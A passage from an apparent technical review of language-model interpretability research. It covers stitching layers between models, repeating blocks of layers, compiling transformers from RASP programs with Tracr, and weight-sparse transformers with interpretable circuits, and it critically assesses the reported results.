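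Only the converted stream at one layer passes between the models. On other passages from Alpaca, the conversion explained 56% of the variation in Pythia's activations and 59% in RWKV's. When the researchers paired the tokens at random, the conversion did worse than always predicting the average, so the match depends on the individual tokens. Even when the connector encoded and decoded activations within a single model, it recovered only about 70% of the variation.

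The table compares the original models with two of the stitched ones. ARC-Easy and SciQ are sets of science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss. A model with a perplexity of 45 is, on average, as uncertain as one choosing among 45 equally likely tokens.

| Model | ARC-Easy | SciQ | Perplexity on Alpaca | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
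|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone | 65.3% | 81.0% | 5.19 | 16.22 |
| RWKV alone | 61.8% | 67.0% | 3.42 | 11.33 |
| 5 Pythia blocks, then 27 RWKV blocks | 62.2% | 69.2% | 3.85 | 45.00 |
| 5 RWKV blocks, then 27 Pythia blocks | 59.6% | 70.9% | 6.40 | 93.87 |

All eight stitched models were significantly less accurate than Pythia on both sets of questions. Only the model in the last row was significantly more accurate than RWKV, by 3.9 points on SciQ. That advantage disappeared when the researchers scored answers by their total probability instead of adjusting for length, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. When RWKV came first, joining the models later made accuracy much worse. With 25 RWKV blocks followed by 7 Pythia blocks, it fell to 47.0% on ARC-Easy and 51.1% on SciQ.

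Some of the loss comes from the connector itself. Sending Pythia's own activations through it after the fifth block, and then continuing in Pythia, cut accuracy on SciQ from 81.0% to 74.8%.

The stitched model with 5 Pythia blocks needs 84.4% less memory than Pythia for the keys and values of earlier tokens, because only its Pythia blocks store them. But RWKV alone stores none and is about as accurate, so there is little reason to prefer the stitched model.

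On Wikipedia text, both stitched models were far worse than either original model. The connector's narrow training seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers replaced it with an affine map fitted to Wikipedia text, the perplexity of the Pythia-to-RWKV model fell from 45.00 to 21.73, still worse than either model alone. They conclude that frozen models from different families can be partly joined in one favourable case, but that this does not show that the models share a general representation of meaning. They trained only one connector, from one random seed.

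### Choosing where to join

Kotama and colleagues always joined layers with the same number, such as layer 4 to layer 4. But when they fitted a linear map between every pair of layers, the layer with the same number gave the best fit for only 3 of RWKV's 32 layers.

Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, choose the joining point by similarity instead. They train a small probe at each layer to predict the model's output from that layer's activations, which in a language model means the next token. They then give each possible joining point a score:

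score = D(i, j) / D(j, j + 1)

Here i is the last layer used from the first model, and j is the layer of the second model whose output the connector should imitate. D is the KL divergence between the predictions of two probes. The score is low if layers i and j lead to similar predictions and layer j + 1 changes the predictions a lot. Sanyal and colleagues reason that a layer that changes the predictions more can compensate for more of a mismatch.

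They tested this by joining the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B to the later layers of Llama 3.2 3B. The comparison method chose joining points by counting layers. They trained all the stitched models on 60% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on the remaining 40%.

| Joining point chosen by | Size of stitched model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
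|---|---|---|---|
| Layer count | 1.6 billion | 0.576 | 0.304 |
| Similarity | 1.4 billion | 0.593 | 0.337 |
| Layer count | 2.7 billion | 0.631 | 0.353 |
| Similarity | 2.6 billion | 0.645 | 0.379 |

Similarity gave higher scores in both comparisons, with slightly smaller models, but the margins are only 0.014 to 0.033, and there is no measure of how much each score would vary between training runs. ROUGE is also a rough guide to whether an answer is true, because it counts the words and word pairs the answer shares with a reference answer. The evidence from image models is stronger. Across stitched versions of one family, the score correlated with lost accuracy at 0.84, compared with 0.28 for a standard measure of similarity between layers.

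The Llama results also cannot show how much the original layers contributed. Sanyal and colleagues do not make clear whether they trained only the connector or the Llama layers too, and they give no scores for the original models after the same training.

### Connecting whole models

Other designs keep every layer of each model and let the models exchange information as they run. Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, call theirs CALM. It connects a large general model to a smaller specialised one through cross-attention, in which one model attends to the other's activations. At regular intervals, the general model's stream H supplies the queries. The specialised model's stream A, which a trained projection resizes, supplies the keys and values. The general model then adds the result to its own stream:

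H′ = H + CrossAttention(H, projected A)

One experiment tested whether two models could do something together that neither could do alone. The specialised model had memorised 25,000 pairs, each matching a short string to a number. It replaced the strings in an expression with the right numbers 98.1% of the time, but solved only 4.2% of ordinary arithmetic problems. The general model solved 73.7% of the arithmetic problems but had learned none of the pairs. Bansal and colleagues report that the connected models could solve arithmetic problems written with strings from the whole set, even though the connector's training examples used only 20% of the strings.

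This is good evidence that the connector draws on the specialised model, because the connector never saw the numbers for the other 80%. It is less certain which part does the arithmetic, because the paper describes the training examples as arithmetic problems in one place and as substitutions in another. If they were arithmetic problems, the connector might have learned to do part of the calculation.

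Zhang, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *BTS*, connect several models at once. Their method, Branch-Train-Stitch, starts with copies of one 2.7-billion-parameter model and trains three of them further, on code, mathematics and languages other than English. The unchanged original acts as a hub. After every five layers, a stitch layer moves information either from the three experts into the hub or from the hub into the experts. When it moves information into the hub, the hub's new state is:

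h₀′ = g₀h₀ + g₁W₁h₁ + g₂W₂h₂ + g₃W₃h₃

The matrices W convert the experts' states to the hub's coordinates. The weights g add up to 1 and depend on the hub's state at each token, so the hub can use mostly the code expert for one token and mostly the mathematics expert for the next. Training at this stage changes only the stitch layers, which contain 264 million of the combined model's 11 billion parameters.

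Zhang and colleagues report that this method had the best average score of those they compared, including some that retrained more than 7 billion parameters. But all four models started as the same model, so their coordinates were probably similar before any stitching. The result is weak evidence that the method would work for models with separate origins.

### What a working stitch shows

A trained connector can perform computations as well as translate between models. Suppose the first model's stream contains two numbers, m and n, in separate directions, and the next layer of the second model needs their sum. An affine connector can add them, so the stitched model would work even though neither model's layers had computed the sum. A connector with nonlinear units could perform more complicated steps.

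Kotama and colleagues cite an extreme example from Smith and colleagues (2025), who found that stitching can succeed between networks for different tasks, between images and birdsong recordings, and even when the input is randomly generated clusters rather than a network's activations. Some of those connectors were trained directly on the final task, which encourages a connector to solve the task by any available means. Training it to match activations instead reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since Smith and colleagues also found apparent matches with that method.

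A more direct control is to put the same connector inside a single model and train it in the same way. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, did this with two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. The models have 24 layers each, and the task was to classify satellite images. These are the results with the connector at layer 22:

| Model | Accuracy |
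|---|---|
| DINOv2, no connector | 46.7% |
| SigLIP2, no connector | 53.5% |
| DINOv2 with the connector | 69.9% |
| SigLIP2 with the connector | 68.9% |
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | 71.8% |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | 72.2% |

Stitching SigLIP2 into DINOv2 adds only 2.3 points beyond what the connector alone provides. The stitched model scores 18.7 points higher than the better of the two original models, but the control shows that DINOv2 gains most of that from the connector. Combining the models helped more in some other cases. With the connector at layer 6, stitching DINOv2 into SigLIP2 gave a score of 59.8%, compared with 50.5% for the better control.

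To check whether the second model's layers contribute anything, Kotama and colleagues also sent the output of Pythia's first five blocks straight to Pythia's output layer. Accuracy was 26.8% on ARC-Easy and 30.5% on SciQ, compared with 62.2% and 69.2% when 27 RWKV blocks followed. The RWKV blocks were therefore doing useful computation on Pythia's activations. The other direction did not pass this test, because the model with 5 RWKV blocks and 27 Pythia blocks was no more accurate than Pythia with its last five blocks removed.

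A simpler connector can do less computation of its own, so success with one is better evidence that the models' parts are compatible. Replacing the nonlinear connector with an affine map changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points from Pythia to RWKV, but cut it by 8 to 23 points from RWKV to Pythia. The larger drop might have occurred because the models represent information differently, or because the nonlinear connector had been doing some of the computation.

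The obvious alternative to designs such as CALM is to train one model on the new material. Bansal and colleagues compared CALM with versions of the general model trained further on languages with little available text, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights. CALM did better than both, which suggests that the specialised model contributed something that the extra training did not.

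A failed stitch is ambiguous too, because the parts may be compatible but the connector poorly trained. When Mai and colleagues joined DINOv2 to SigLIP2 at layer 2 and trained the connector only on the classification task, the stitched model scored 25.1%. It scored 51.7% when they first trained the connector to make the stitched model's final activations match SigLIP2's. Matching activations only at the joining point was less reliable, because later layers could amplify small errors. Zhang and Xin (2026), whom Kotama and colleagues cite, found a similar problem in small Pythia models. A linear map explained 88% of the variation in the receiving model's activations, but using the converted activations still hurt performance on multi-step reasoning tasks.

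### Parts much larger than a circuit

All these experiments join long runs of layers or whole models. In the two models that Kotama and colleagues examined most closely, the shortest run is five blocks. In Pythia, those five blocks contain 160 attention heads, whereas Dahiya and Blondin transplanted a single head. A long run brings most of its internal dependencies with it. For example, it may include both heads of an induction circuit.

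In an ordinary stitch, the first model supplies the entire stream and the second model's early layers do not run. A transplanted circuit would also have to connect differently, by reading a stream that the receiver's own components wrote and adding its output without disturbing the other components that use that stream.

Connectors are also large compared with a circuit. One attention head in Pythia-6.9b has about 2.1 million weights. An affine map between two streams of 4,096 dimensions has about 16.8 million, and the connector between Pythia and RWKV is 128 times the size of the head. A connector this large, trained around a single transplanted head, could learn to perform the head's function without the head.

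Fitting the maps on general text and then building them into the component's own weights would avoid most of this risk. Chen and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders. For a head's output-value matrix W, leaving out the constant terms, the same method would give:

W′ = P W P′

P′ converts the larger model's stream to the smaller model's coordinates, and P converts the head's output back. This is the previous section's conversion, with two trained maps replacing a rotation and its inverse. The maps would never be trained on the head's task, and the converted head would need no separate connector when it runs.

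Chen and colleagues converted autoencoder features and other directions in the stream, but not attention heads. One feature in GPT-2 Small makes a later head attend to the marker at the start of the text, which effectively switches that head off. After conversion to GPT-2 Medium, the feature had the same effect on a head there, though they also saw it have the opposite effect in that model. They also converted directions that make a model answer in a particular language, moving them between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The converted directions worked almost as well as the receiving model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others.

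## Can a block of layers be repeated as a unit?

A model can also run a block of layers twice in a row, feeding the block's output back into its first layer before continuing to the later layers. This requires no connecting layer, training or new weights. If repeating the block improves the model's performance, the block can use its own output, which is modest evidence that it works as a unit.

The idea reached a wide audience in March 2026 through David Noel Ng's blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy*. In 2024, Ng had taken first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models, with a language model that ran seven of its middle layers twice. He concluded that training divides the middle of a model into circuits that work only when they run whole.

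### Seven layers run twice

Qwen2-72B has 80 layers, numbered 0 to 79. Ng's version runs them in this order:

0, 1, …, 51, 45, 46, …, 51, 52, …, 79

Each token therefore passes through 87 layers instead of 80. Ng got the idea partly from Goliath-120b, which alternates layers from two fine-tuned models. Goliath works even though some of its layers receive the output of layers that came later in the original models.

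To choose the block, Ng tested every possible combination of start and end points, a total of 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 blocks. Running the leaderboard's benchmarks on all of them would have taken years of computing time, so he used two quick tests. One had 16 arithmetic questions, such as finding the cube root of 74,088,893,247, and the model had to answer them without showing any working. The other used EQ-Bench, in which the model reads descriptions of social situations and rates how strongly a person would feel certain emotions.

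The arithmetic test's partial credit favours answers with the right number of digits. If the answer is 4,302,459, a model that writes 430,245 gets the first six digits right but scores 0.86, while a guess of 4,000,000 scores 0.93. A repeated block could raise the score by making the model write complete numbers, without improving its arithmetic.

Ng then repeated the same seven layers in a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and submitted the result to the leaderboard. He reports each improvement as a percentage of the original score, and the last column gives them in points.

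| Benchmark | New score | Relative change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.96 | −2.05% | −1.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 58.77 | +2.51% | +1.4 |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 38.97 | +8.16% | +2.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.90 | +2.58% | +0.5 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 23.72 | +17.72% | +3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 49.20 | +0.31% | +0.2 |
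| Average | 44.75 | +2.61% | +1.1 |

The average rose by only 1.1 points, so first place depended mostly on the strong model Ng started with. In his summary on Hacker News, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, Ng says the model improved on all the benchmarks, but its IFEval score fell.

Ng had not used the leaderboard's benchmarks to choose the block, so in that respect the leaderboard was a fair test. But he reports no leaderboard scores for other seven-layer blocks, so the result shows that repeating layers can help without showing that these seven work as a unit. By early 2026 the top four models on the leaderboard were derived from his. However, all four had been trained further, and Ng acknowledges that some models submitted to the leaderboard seemed to have been trained on the test questions.

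### The case for indivisible circuits

Before trying blocks, Ng repeated single middle layers, and scores almost always fell. He reasoned that if each of these layers made a general improvement to the representation, an extra pass through any of them should help at least a little. He therefore compared the layers to steps in a recipe: repeating one step achieves little, but repeating the whole sequence lets the model refine its first result.

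Ng's clearest evidence for boundaries comes from a newer model, GLM-4.7. Repeating blocks that started at layer 35 improved arithmetic only if they ended between layers 43 and 46. Shorter blocks had no effect or lowered the scores, and longer ones lost the benefit. The same blocks did not stand out on the emotion test, so Ng suggests that they contain a circuit for mathematics and that a different circuit begins just after it.

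His results for Qwen2-72B fit this account less well. Repeating a block improved arithmetic almost regardless of where the block started, as long as it ended before about layer 60. If the model had one indivisible circuit in layers 45 to 51, repeating blocks that contained only part of it should not have helped. The emotion scores did show a more distinct region around the chosen block.

Even a block with sharp boundaries would be much larger than a circuit in the usual sense and could contain many circuits or parts of them.

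### Refinement without boundaries

A rival explanation is that middle layers make small, similar improvements to one shared representation. Extra passes could then help even if the layers don't divide into blocks with separate functions. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) traces this idea to earlier work that described residual networks as refining one estimate layer by layer.

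Ng rejected this explanation because repeating single layers did not help. But a layer can refine a representation and still do harm when it runs twice, because the layers after it were trained on the result of one pass. For example, if a layer adds 8 to some quantity and later layers were trained on values near 8, a second full pass might raise it to 16.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, avoid this by taking smaller steps. If g(x) is the output of a layer or block for input x, each of K passes makes only a fraction of the usual change:

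x_new = x + (g(x) − x) / K

With K = 2, the first pass in the example adds 4. The second pass recalculates the change from this halfway point and might add 3.5, for a total of 7.5. The result stays near the value that later layers normally receive, but the second pass can correct the first. Chen and colleagues' final method also averages this result with the block's normal output. Researchers call these smaller steps damping.

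Both explanations require the middle layers to use a common format, because layer 45 could not otherwise use layer 51's output. Ng looked for such a format in his second post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*. He ran a factual sentence and a line of poetry through Qwen3.5-27B, each in English and Chinese. On average, activations were more similar between translations of the same text (0.920) than between different texts in the same language (0.882).

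The contrast looked much stronger when he subtracted the average of the four activations at each layer, but the subtraction itself causes part of this. It makes the four vectors add up to zero, and if they are also equal in length, the average cosine similarity between pairs is −1/3. So if the translations have positive similarity, some other pairs must have negative similarity. Four sentences is also a very small sample, and we couldn't tell from a common format whether the layers that share it form separate circuits.

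### Most of the gain from one layer

Ng's second post also tests repetition in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. He searched with 16 arithmetic questions and 16 social scenarios, then retested 397 of the best arrangements on 120 questions and 139 scenarios. Four of them offered the best trade-offs between score and extra computation:

| Layers repeated | Extra layer passes | Gain in arithmetic | Gain on emotions | Total gain |
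|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| 31–33 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.097 | 0.118 |
| 30–34 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| 26–33 | 8 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.129 |

Repeating layer 33 alone gave 87% of the best block's total gain. Ng reads this as support for a small core circuit around layers 30 to 34. But he argued in his first post that repeating one step of a circuit achieves little, and here it achieves most of the benefit. If his theory can accommodate both results, neither counts as evidence for it until he makes its predictions more precise.

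The retest also shows how unreliable the small tests were. Repeating layer 33 raised the emotion score by 0.095 on 139 scenarios, whereas no repeat of a single layer had raised it by more than 0.013 on the original 16. The search had also favoured a block of 11 layers, with a total gain of 0.210, and an arrangement of four blocks, with a gain of 0.240. In the retest no arrangement gained more than 0.129, so these gains shrank by at least 39% and 46%. The different questions may explain part of this, but some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks the best of thousands of noisy scores. The retest's four winners were chosen from 397 candidates, so their gains may be slightly inflated too.

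An informal replication, Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%*, scanned all 666 blocks in Qwen3-4B with 32 questions of the same kinds. Repeating layer 21 once raised the combined score by 11.9%, while the best block, which added 22 layers, raised it by only 14.0%. Of the 35 single-layer repeats, 14 beat the original model. That count alone is unimpressive, because random variation would make about half of them look better. Their location is stronger evidence, since most of the helpful layers lie between 17 and 26 and noise would have scattered them through the model. A wide band of individually helpful layers fits refinement better than it fits a circuit that must run whole.

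### Controlled tests

In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) took up Ng's idea and tried repeating and skipping every block of layers in Qwen3-8B, using questions from six MMLU-Pro subjects. Repeating or skipping a block with layers on both sides of layer 6 ruined accuracy. Skipping layers after layer 25 did little harm. Repeating layers 18 to 22 gave the largest improvement.

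Westerhoff and colleagues also compared the next-token predictions at each layer and found boundaries in the same two places. These results support dividing the model into early, middle and late stages, but don't show that the middle stage consists of several circuits. They describe their evidence as correlational and limited to one model and one benchmark.

**Size of the block.** Chen and colleagues varied the number of layers they repeated in the middle of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, using two half-strength passes. They measured average accuracy on 16 tasks:

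| Layers repeated | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 points |
| 2 | +0.06 points |
| 3 | +0.21 points |
| 4 | +0.55 points |
| 6 | −0.82 points |
| 12 | −0.63 points |
| All 28 | −27.73 points |

This resembles Ng's pattern, since repeating four layers did better than repeating one, and repeating six did worse than repeating none. But if later layers can tolerate only a limited amount of change, that would explain the pattern without circuits. In three other models, Chen and colleagues compared only blocks of three and four layers. Both sizes helped, so it is unclear whether longer blocks would have done worse there too. The differences among the shorter blocks are also too small to interpret without a measure of their uncertainty.

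**Order of the layers.** If a block is a recipe, the model should have to finish it before starting again. Chen and colleagues compared this order with one that runs each layer several times before moving to the next. For a block of three layers and two passes, the orders are:

- whole block: 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3
- layer by layer: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3

In ordinary transformers, the two orders gave broadly similar results. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks (the experts), running layer by layer usually worked better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model routing tokens to different experts each time it repeats the whole block. This comparison is the most direct evidence against Ng's account, although it used damped passes and Ng used full-strength ones.

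Sukthanker and Cameron repeated seven-layer windows of Qwen3-8B with damping, moving the window two layers at a time, and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks. Repeating windows that started in the first seven layers destroyed the model's performance. Windows that started at layers 8 to 16 helped, and later ones had no effect or reduced accuracy. If the benefit came from one seven-layer circuit, moving the window by two layers would leave part of that circuit out. Refinement predicts a broad range of helpful positions like this one.

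**Strength of the passes.** Chen and colleagues found that full-strength repetition almost always lowered accuracy, and six passes lowered one model's average by 17.7 points. Sukthanker and Cameron repeated seven layers of Qwen3-8B at full strength, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 76.3% to 54.0%. But Ng's gains came from full-strength repetition, and Westerhoff and colleagues also found gains from it in Qwen3-8B. Westerhoff and colleagues repeated different layers than Sukthanker and Cameron did and used multiple-choice questions, whereas MATH-500 needs long solutions in which small errors can build up. Either difference might explain the conflict.

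Damping is not a complete solution either. In a toy network that Chen and colleagues trained, the error was 0.015 with a single pass, 2.88 with two full passes, and 0.36 with two damped passes.

### How much of the gain is real?

Chen and colleagues made 45 comparisons across seven families of models. Accuracy rose by more than 0.3 points in 27 of them, fell by more than 0.3 points in six, and changed by less than that in the other 12. The largest gain was 2.6 points. They describe their method as a single recipe, but their main results show the best configuration for each family, and choosing the best may have inflated the larger gains. In a cleaner test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, they chose in advance which layers to repeat, and accuracy rose on all eight benchmarks, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

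A search can also find a block that improves the score without improving the model. Sukthanker and Cameron searched for a block to repeat in Qwen3-1.7B and found one that reduced perplexity by 17.1%. Making the original model less confident in its predictions reduced perplexity by 27.4%. When they set each version to its best level of confidence, the repeated block raised perplexity by 12.2%, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 68.2% to 59.2%.

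Repeating layers can also help a model give its answer in the right format. Westerhoff and colleagues re-examined a system that chooses which layers to skip or repeat for each question. In the original setup, all of the system's gain came from correcting the format of answers, and one fixed arrangement of layers corrected it better. When the prompt already ensured the right format, the system's top choice was always to run the layers normally.

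They also searched for arrangements of layers that corrected individual wrong answers. Undoing one change in such an arrangement usually brought the error back. This doesn't show that the repeated layers form an indivisible unit, because a search that stops when it finds the right answer will often find arrangements that only just produce it, and these would be fragile whether or not the layers form a unit. On MMLU-Pro, the arrangements depended on the position of the correct option rather than the content of the question.

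Sukthanker and Cameron also tested whether training makes repetition more useful. They fine-tuned pairs of models on the same data, one with a repeated block and one without. In models with 0.8 billion parameters, the version with repetition scored 48.3% and the other scored 44.2%. Part of this gain came from finishing more answers, but some remained when both versions had to finish in time. In models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, none of their standard training methods produced a significant gain. Ng had suggested that larger models have more clearly separated circuits and should benefit more, but these results suggest the opposite, at least within this range of sizes.

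### Removing, rearranging and copying layers

If the middle of a model consisted of circuits that worked only when complete, removing a few layers should disable some of those circuits. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) removed blocks of layers from several open models, then briefly fine-tuned the remaining layers to repair the damage. In some models, they could remove up to half the layers before question-answering performance fell much.

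This weakens the idea that every layer is an essential step, but gives little evidence about where circuits begin and end. The fine-tuning could have rebuilt some of the lost functions, and question answering may not need the circuits that were lost. The layers that can be skipped may also differ from those that are useful to repeat. In Qwen3-8B, Westerhoff and colleagues could skip layers after 25 without much harm, but the best layers to repeat were 18 to 22.

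Running layers in parallel tests more directly whether their order matters, because a layer can't use the output of another layer that runs at the same time. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) did this with neighbouring layers. In Llama 2 7B, performance on harder benchmarks fell steeply when the change covered more than 14 consecutive layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, changing 12 consecutive layers left the model with 83.6% of its original MMLU score, and fine-tuning those layers raised this to 94.4%. The order of the layers matters, but many neighbouring layers do not strictly depend on each other.

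A repeated unit can also be smaller than a layer. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, duplicated only the attention part of the first layers, once or twice, and often saw significant gains, with or without fine-tuning. Repeating whole layers usually does the most damage in this part of the model. The gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that only complete blocks of middle layers are worth repeating, though the MLPs might be why repeating whole early layers is harmful.

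Other methods copy layers and then train the enlarged model, and Sukthanker and Cameron give the language model SOLAR 10.7B as an example. Its success does not help decide between the explanations, because training can give each copy a new function and adapt the layers around it. Training can even make the choice of layers less important. After Sukthanker and Cameron trained Qwen3-8B with a repeated block, their carefully chosen block was no longer clearly better than a random arrangement on the three benchmarks they had used before.

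How a model is built also affects which layers it can repeat. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) studied models that gained layers during training. Repeating their middle blocks consistently improved performance, and the best candidates were usually the third and fourth of six four-layer blocks. The blocks that are useful to repeat might therefore result from how layers were added during training, rather than from a division that every transformer develops.

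### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The existing evidence favours refinement within a broad middle stage, but none of these studies compares the two explanations directly on a block with apparently sharp boundaries. Ng's arithmetic block in GLM-4.7 would be a good candidate. Researchers could change the second pass in three ways:

| Change | If the block is an indivisible circuit | If its layers refine one representation |
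|---|---|---|
| Run each layer twice before the next | The gain disappears | The gain is about the same |
| Move the start and end by one layer | The gain disappears | The gain changes gradually |
| Leave one layer out of the second pass | The gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |

Researchers would have to choose the block on one set of questions and test it on another. They would also need to tune the damping separately for each version, since a version might otherwise fail only because it changed the representation too much. Repeating random blocks of the same length would show how much extra computation helps on its own.

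The test would need far more than 16 questions. Suppose repeating a block changes whether the model is right on 10% of questions. If these changes were random, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 16 questions and 1 point with 1,000. Reliably detecting a true difference of 1 point would take nearly 8,000 questions.

If the gain did depend on the whole block, researchers could look for a circuit in the usual sense. Repetition makes this easier in one way, because they could ablate a head or an MLP in the second pass while leaving the first pass intact. A component that mattered only in the second pass would help explain the gain, and its effect would not be confused with everything else the layer does.

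## Can models be built so that their circuits are separable?

Developers trained almost all the models discussed so far for accuracy alone, so nothing in their training favored separate circuits. Researchers can instead design models to have separate circuits. The strictest way is to write a transformer's weights directly instead of training them.

### Transformers written as programs

Weiss and colleagues (2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose instructions correspond to things a transformer can do. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformers.

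A variable in RASP holds one value for each token position. An elementwise instruction calculates a new value at each position from the values already there, which an MLP block can do. A select-aggregate instruction selects which positions each position reads from, then averages a variable over them, which an attention head can do.

The following program does the same job as the one in Miller and colleagues' test of ablation methods, calculating what share of the tokens so far are "x":

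```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line is one step and the last two lines together are another. For the input "x a c x", the compiled model works like this:

| Layer | What it writes | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | Nothing | – | – | – | – |
| MLP 1 | is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
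| MLP 2 | Nothing | – | – | – | – |

Two layers do nothing because the compiler always alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention.

The compiler translates each instruction separately, then places the resulting components in layers so that each one runs after its inputs are ready. It gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable, and reserves them throughout the network. Of the 14 dimensions in this model's stream, twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant), one holds is_x, and one holds frac_prevs.

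The reserved dimensions provide the interface that trained circuits lack. Suppose a programmer wants to add a third step that tests whether more than half the tokens are "x". The new component would only need to read the dimension that holds frac_prevs. It could occupy the unused second MLP layer, and no existing component would have to change.

Larger programs can reuse whole subroutines. One such subroutine, selector_width, counts how many positions an attention pattern selects. Its attention head computes 1/(1 + w), where w is the count, and an MLP block converts this to w. A sorting program uses selector_width to count how many numbers are smaller than each number in a list. For the list 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1. A second attention head then moves each number to the position given by its count, which produces 10, 20, 30.

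Composable circuits are therefore possible in a transformer. However, Lindner and colleagues simplify the architecture by leaving out layer normalisation, a component that also complicates transplants between trained models.

### What reserved dimensions cost

A numerical variable needs one dimension, but a categorical variable needs one for each value it can take. Two categorical variables with 50 possible values each need 100 dimensions, and a variable that records every combination of the two needs another 2,500. The compiler also reserves these dimensions in layers that never use them.

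Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all the other weights frozen. The program for counting "x" worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, and worse with fewer than 6. The projection dropped the dimensions for irrelevant tokens and stored positions in overlapping directions, a form of superposition.

Compression also changed the interface of the sorting program. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original model's. The original model had one dimension for each target position, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. A component written for the old format would fail to read the new one. Training can thus change a documented interface unless something forces the model to keep it.

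RASP also cannot express the many circuits in language models that raise or lower the probability of a token instead of computing an exact answer. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way.

### Adding written parts to trained models

A more practical option might be to compile one function and put it into a model that has learned everything else. Lindner and colleagues suggest adapting their compiler to produce a replacement for part of a trained model, mainly to check whether researchers have understood that part. As a precedent, they cite Nanda and colleagues (2023), who worked out how a small transformer performs modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. Replacing some of the transformer's components with an idealised, handwritten version could improve its performance.

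That model did only one task, and the handwritten parts replaced components whose inputs and outputs the researchers already understood. Adding a new function to a language model would be harder. An engineer could widen the residual stream and reserve the extra dimensions for the compiled function. Existing components would have no weights connected to those dimensions, so they would not interfere with the function.

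The function would still need inputs and outputs. Some component would have to translate the model's representation of, say, a list of numbers into the compiled format, and later components would have to learn when to use the result. A trained connecting layer could do both, but, as in stitching, it might learn part of the function itself. Engineers could check for this by replacing the compiled function with a random one and retraining the connections.

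### Holding most weights at zero

A less restrictive approach lets training find the circuits but limits the number of connections they can use. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many dimensions.

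After each training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with a dense model and gradually lower the number of weights they keep, usually over the first half of training. They also make activations mildly sparse, keeping about a quarter of them at each point.

To compare circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value. Each node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single dimension that a layer reads or writes, and each edge is one nonzero weight.

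Circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in the dense model at the same pretraining loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact severely damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. To show that each circuit is specific to its task, researchers would also have to measure how much ablating it harms performance on the other 19 tasks.

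The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP layer writes two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it raises the logit of the matching mark.

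The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Someone reusing the circuit could check the other 32 by hand. In a dense model with a stream of 2,048 dimensions, two MLP neurons alone would have 8,192 connections.

The other circuits the researchers examined closely are less isolated. One decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and components the researchers left out of their description add 1,217 more. They also removed some redundant components and scaled up others to compensate. They warn that doing this carelessly can hide superposition.

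A detailed account of a circuit can help a builder predict when it will fail. In the bracket circuit, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above the threshold that indicates a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Ten tokens into a nested list with two open brackets, the average is 0.2, so the model closes both. After 20 tokens, the average has fallen to 0.1, so the model wrongly closes only one.

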